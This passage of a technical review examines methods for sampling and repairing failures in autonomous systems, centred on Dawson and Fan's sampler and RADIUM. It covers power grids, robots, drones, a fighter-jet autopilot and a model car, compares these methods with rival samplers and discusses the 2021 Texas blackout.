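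The theorem's conclusion can also be badly wrong. Suppose the table is changed so that design 2 is 5 below the threshold in both conditions, while design 1 is 5 above it in condition 1 and 5 below it in condition 2. Design 1 now fails half the time and design 2 never does. The theorem's formula gives design 1 a probability of 0.7%, but alternating the two rules leads to about 20%. When design 2 is in place, neither condition is worse, so the failure step picks the harmless condition 2 half the time. Both designs do equally well in that condition, so the next repair step is as likely to pick design 1 as design 2.

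Larger populations reduce this problem, because ten failures are much less likely to all be harmless than one is. The software also picks the best of several designs at the end. The mistake therefore matters less for the algorithm than for the theorem, but it means there is no proof that the alternating loop favours safe designs.

### Rival samplers

Other groups have developed failure samplers that need no derivatives and so can test commercial software without access to its inner workings. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two such samplers on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the sampler adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain random sampling produced no collisions in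 2,000 runs.

One of the two methods, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to cause collisions with the most likely errors possible. It produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the collisions tended to follow a similar pattern. The other method trains a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. It generates a batch of sensor errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the network on them and repeats. Only nine of its 300 runs ended in a collision, at a computing cost of 52 cents each, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing. But these collisions were more varied and needed much more likely errors. In four of the nine, braking could no longer have prevented the crash by the end. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

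They aim to sample from the prior restricted to collisions, which doesn't depend on the units of cost. RADIUM approaches the same distribution when α is large. Because real sensor noise is difficult to measure, they set the prior to the largest errors that a safety specification would allow. Their software then groups the failures into typical patterns to help engineers diagnose the cause, but it doesn't repair the planner.

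*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) is closer to Dawson and Fan's combination of prediction and repair because it uses sampled failures to make a car's planning more robust at an intersection. A single diffusion model for all four approach roads missed failures on three of them because it learned mostly from the north road, where collisions were far more frequent. Training a separate model for each road solved this, but it requires knowing in advance how to divide the failures.

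In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) offer engineers a more direct way to estimate the probability of failure. They use importance sampling, but search for failures in a simplified space that a neural network can translate back into real conditions. They tested the method on simulated racing cars and on an aircraft ground-avoidance system, a problem Dawson and Fan also used.

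It is hard to say which approach finds more failures for the same computing time, because the groups compared their methods with different baselines. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), which introduced the diffusion method, compared it with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the most dangerous samples. Warner and colleagues compared it with adaptive stress testing and random sampling. Dawson and colleagues compared RADIUM with gradient-based searches and Learning to Collide, an older black-box method.

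## Results on power grids and robots

In 2023, Dawson and Fan tested the sampling method on five simulated systems: an electricity network, a team of search robots, a formation of drones, an F-16 fighter jet and the bottle-pushing arm. They compared it with two simpler methods, adversarial gradient descent (the gradient-based form of adversarial optimisation) and domain randomisation, which optimises a design against random conditions from the prior. Each method produced a design and a list of predicted failures. Dawson and Fan then ran each design under 100,000 random conditions to check for failures worse than those predicted.

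### Power lines that fail

The operator of an electricity network decides in advance how much each generator should produce. The schedule should be cheap, but the network should also keep working if a line fails. Dawson and Fan used two test networks that come with MATPOWER, a software package for power-system research. One has 14 buses (the junctions where generators, customers and lines meet) and 20 lines, and the other has 57 buses and 80 lines.

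The design parameters, 32 in the small network and 98 in the large one, set the output and voltage of every generator and the power that customers draw at each bus. The simulator solves the equations for alternating current to find the resulting voltages and power flows. The cost is the expense of generation plus a heavy penalty for breaking limits on voltage, generator output or demand.

Each line has one exogenous parameter and a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. On average, one line fails in the small network and four in the large one. In this model, a line counts as failed once its admittance, a measure of how easily it carries current, drops below half its normal value, whereas a real line that trips loses all of it. Dawson and Fan don't give the standard deviation of this parameter's normal distribution. If it is 1, only about one failed line in 800 loses 90% of its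 admittance, so the random tests mostly involved weakened lines rather than disconnected ones.

Both simpler methods made their designs look safer than they were. The designs coped with every listed failure, but the random tests revealed a long tail of much costlier outcomes. The sampler's list closely matched the worst outcomes for its own design. Its schedules cost more in good conditions, because low cost and robustness conflict in this problem, but very costly outcomes were much rarer.

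Domain randomisation may have done badly partly because it used so few conditions. Every method had the same population size, which was ten for the grids, and Dawson and colleagues say the version in their 2024 comparison used a fixed random set. Ten random draws have about a 60% chance of missing a failure that occurs 5% of the time. Dawson and Fan's own 2022 method used 512 draws, and domain randomisation with that many would have been a stronger baseline.

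In an example reported by MIT News, conventional searches identified one power line as the most vulnerable, but the sampler found that a complete blackout could occur if a second line failed too. "Our method can discover hidden correlations in the system," Dawson said. Under the prior, any given pair of lines fails together once in 400 draws, or about 250 times in 100,000 random tests. Unless the blackout requires both lines to fail almost completely, plain random testing would probably have found it too. The example therefore shows a weakness of searching for a single worst case more clearly than a need for MCMC.

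### The Texas blackout

In February 2021, winter storms left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas without power, many of them for days. Dawson told MIT News that the crisis made him wonder "whether we could have predicted it beforehand". The grid model he and Fan later used could not have predicted the outages, because it leaves out their main causes.

The blackout began with power plants rather than power lines. An average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was out of action in Texas for over two days, nearly half the state's record winter demand, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a report by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees grid reliability. In its preliminary findings, *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), FERC ranked freezing as the largest cause, especially frozen instruments and ice on wind turbine blades,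 followed by problems with the natural gas supply.

The Texas grid operator's own count is similar. At the worst moment, on the morning of 16 February, 51,173 megawatts were unavailable, according to T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event*. Weather accounted for 54% of this, outages that had begun earlier for 15%, equipment problems for 14%, fuel shortages for 12%, and the loss of transmission lines for only 2%.

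Power lines did cause trouble in neighbouring regions. FERC found that MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, cut more than 2,000 megawatts of demand at various times to avoid overloading its lines. But those lines were carrying unusually large flows westward because generators to the west had failed.

Dawson and Fan's exogenous parameters cover only the lines, so every generator in their model remains available. An engineer could easily add a parameter for each generator, but treating these parameters as independent would still make a Texas-style failure practically impossible in the model. Suppose a grid has 100 power plants and each is offline 5% of the time. If the outages are independent, the chance of losing 40 or more plants at once is less than one in a trillion trillion. But suppose severe cold occurs 1% of the time and gives each plant a 50% chance of failing.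 The chance of losing 40 or more then rises to about 1%.

The sampling method doesn't require independence. The sampler could find dangerously low temperatures, but only if the engineer thought to include temperature as an exogenous parameter that affects every plant and the gas supply.

### Search teams, drones and a fighter jet

In the search task, a team of robots patrols an area to find hiding robots. The design parameters set the searchers' paths and the exogenous parameters set the hiders' paths. Dawson and Fan tried 6 searchers against 10 hiders, and 12 against 20. Adversarial gradient descent predicted useful failures here, while domain randomisation did not. The sampler's search patterns performed slightly better than those from adversarial gradient descent, but no better than those from domain randomisation.

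Domain randomisation also sometimes achieved a lower average cost than the sampler. Dawson and Fan think this is because randomisation optimises against easier conditions, and they suggest mixing predicted failures with random conditions during repair. A lower average may suit a delivery robot whose failures do little harm, but a grid operator would probably pay more on ordinary days to avoid a blackout.

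The cost function makes the search results harder to interpret. It measures how close the searchers come to each hider, subtracts their sensing range and adds up the results. Suppose there are five hiders and the range is 0.25 metres. If the searchers drive right up to four hiders but the fifth stays 0.5 metres out of range, the cost is 4 × (−0.25) + 0.5 = −0.5. If they only just detect all five, the cost is 0, which is worse. The optimiser can therefore select a run in which a hider escapes over one in which all are detected, although Dawson and Fan define any escape as a failure.

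They also ran the task on real robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Three searchers faced five hiders, because larger teams were difficult to test in the limited space. Hiders following optimised paths easily escaped the original search pattern. After 41 seconds of computation, the method produced plans that prevented the hiders from escaping easily.

The drones must reach a goal while keeping their radio network connected. They fly in teams of five or ten, and 1,280 exogenous parameters describe the wind and the strength of the radio links. Both simpler methods again wrongly indicated that their flight plans were safe, and the sampler's plans were substantially better.

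The F-16 starts in a dive at about 1,500 feet, and its autopilot must pull up before it hits the ground. An existing controller cannot do this safely from every starting position in the test, so Dawson and Fan added a neural network that takes effect below a certain altitude. The network has roughly 1,800 parameters, including that altitude. The exogenous parameters are the starting altitude, the roll and pitch angles, and how fast each angle is changing. MIT News reported that the sampler found a varied set of failures here too, but Dawson and Fan don't say in their discussion how much safer the repaired autopilot was.

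Dawson and Fan deliberately used a simple simulator for the bottle-pushing arm. It treats the bottle as a cylinder on a flat surface and checks whether the push would tip it over or fail to move it. They point out that a rough patch on a real table could catch the bottle's edge and tip it, which the simulator would miss. The simulator could also predict a fall that doesn't happen, because friction usually drops once an object starts to slide.

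When Fan and Dawson tried the original neural network on a real arm, the arm knocked the bottle over because the network did not allow for uncertainty about the centre of mass. With the repaired network, the arm pushed the bottle aside without tipping it. Dawson told MIT News that the real arm had failed and succeeded as predicted. Fan, Dawson and MIT News do not give the number of trials, so it is unclear how reliable the predictions were.

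### When derivatives helped

Derivatives clearly sped up the sampler on the search and grid tasks, and the advantage grew with the number of parameters. Dawson and Fan contradict themselves about the drone formation task, writing in the same sentence that the two samplers performed similarly and that the gradient-based one converged much faster. Overall, they report that derivatives more than halved the number of iterations.

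The results were more mixed for robots that steer by camera. Dawson and colleagues tested RADIUM on simulated cars overtaking and crossing an intersection, a drone flying through obstacles, and a robot grasping a box or mug. Adversarial gradient descent no longer had an advantage over Learning to Collide, which uses no derivatives. They suspect the unreliable derivatives of camera images caused this. Both versions of RADIUM achieved low failure rates, but the gradient-based one was better on only some tasks.

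Computing derivatives also made each simulated run take longer, about 1.3 times as long for the large grid and about 4.5 times as long for the drone with a camera. Every method had the same number of runs. With equal computing time, the gradient-free sampler could have made more than four times as many drone runs, which might have narrowed or reversed the difference.

### The model car

RADIUM's main hardware test used a one-tenth-scale racing car with a depth camera, which measures the distance to objects in view. The car had to overtake two others whose movements were uncertain. One controller followed a planned path, another was meant to keep the car from hitting the one in front, and a neural network adjusted the steering and speed based on the camera image.

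In 1,000 simulated runs under random conditions, the repair lowered the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6%, a drop much too large to be chance. In 20 real runs of each policy, it fell from 25% (five failures) to 5% (one failure), which Dawson and colleagues describe as a fivefold improvement in safety. If the runs were independent, two equally safe policies would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test). If both policies faced the same 20 conditions, a more sensitive comparison would be possible, but the figure would still be at least 12.5%. The real runs also favored the repaired policy, but they don't establish how much safer it is. With one failure in 20 runs, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

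There is stronger evidence that the simulator underestimated the failure rate. The original policy failed nearly six times as often in reality as in simulation. If its true failure rate had been the simulated 4.4%, the chance of five or more failures in 20 runs would have been only about 1 in 700. The simulator was still useful for finding failures, because the failures it predicted also caused crashes in reality.

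The repair may also have made the car safer by making it drive more cautiously. In simulations of the overtaking task, Dawson and colleagues observed that the repaired policy was less aggressive and avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. This may be sensible driving, but because the task was to overtake, safety gained this way could come at the expense of performance. It is hard to tell how much performance the repair sacrificed, since they report failure rates for the real car but not how often it completed the manoeuvre.

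### Failures outside the simulator

RADIUM searches only in simulation, so it would miss a loose cable or a lost data packet, as Dawson and colleagues point out. Fan's lab has since developed several methods that rely more on real tests and human judgment. Of the methods described below, Dawson co-wrote only the paper on CalNF.

In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) use a few real runs to correct a simulator's predictions. They first map the failures that appear in simulation, then run the real robot mainly under conditions that were safe in simulation. A statistical model combines the results to predict failures under other conditions. They used 20 real runs for an arm pushing a T-shaped block and 30 for a model car following a curved path, then tested the predictions on 20 new runs of each. The share of real failures predicted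 correctly rose from 11% to 89% for the arm and from 36% to 100% for the car. The simulators did not model the limits of the arm's reach or the car's tendency to slip at high speed. The correction also made the predictions for the arm slightly too cautious, as accuracy on safe runs fell from 91% to 82%. The method does not repair the failures it predicts.

The lab's newest method, which it developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA, keeps using the simulator while choosing the real tests. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, weight each simulated result by how well the simulator matches the real system under similar conditions. They also favour tests unlike those already done, to avoid repeatedly finding the same failure. In 30 tests of a four-legged robot, about 60% revealed a failure, compared with 50% for a rival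 method. The most severe failures appeared in 20% of the tests, compared with none for the rival, though these figures are averages of only two repetitions.

The simulator helps more when it tracks reality more closely. Parashar and colleagues tested a car's vision system on real road footage, using computer-generated copies of the footage as the simulator. The correlation between the two was about 0.5, and using the simulator raised the share of tests that revealed a failure from 14% to 24%. In a driving task where the correlation was only about 0.15, the simulator added little.

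CalNF, which Dawson and Fan presented in 2025, is a method for analyzing failures that have already happened. In December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights when its scheduling broke down after a winter storm. A crisis like this produces little data compared with years of normal operation, so a neural network trained on it can easily fit noise instead of the cause. CalNF is designed to limit this overfitting, and Dawson and Fan used it to investigate the likely causes of the Southwest crisis.

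Some failures are hard to express as a cost function. In *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask an expert, either a person or a large language model, to judge each test, and use the answers to choose the next one. On a real robot arm, they found some failures caused by the limits of its joints and others caused by gaps in its training data. They repaired one failure by giving the robot better demonstrations. In a driving simulator, they traced missed objects to poor lighting, long distances or both.

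SEED-SET (2026), another method from Parashar, Fan and others, deals with failures that depend on people's values. On a power grid, for example, two schedules may leave the same number of homes without electricity but differ in whose homes they are. The cost function in Dawson and Fan's grid tests gives such schedules the same score if they cost the same and break the limits by the same amount.
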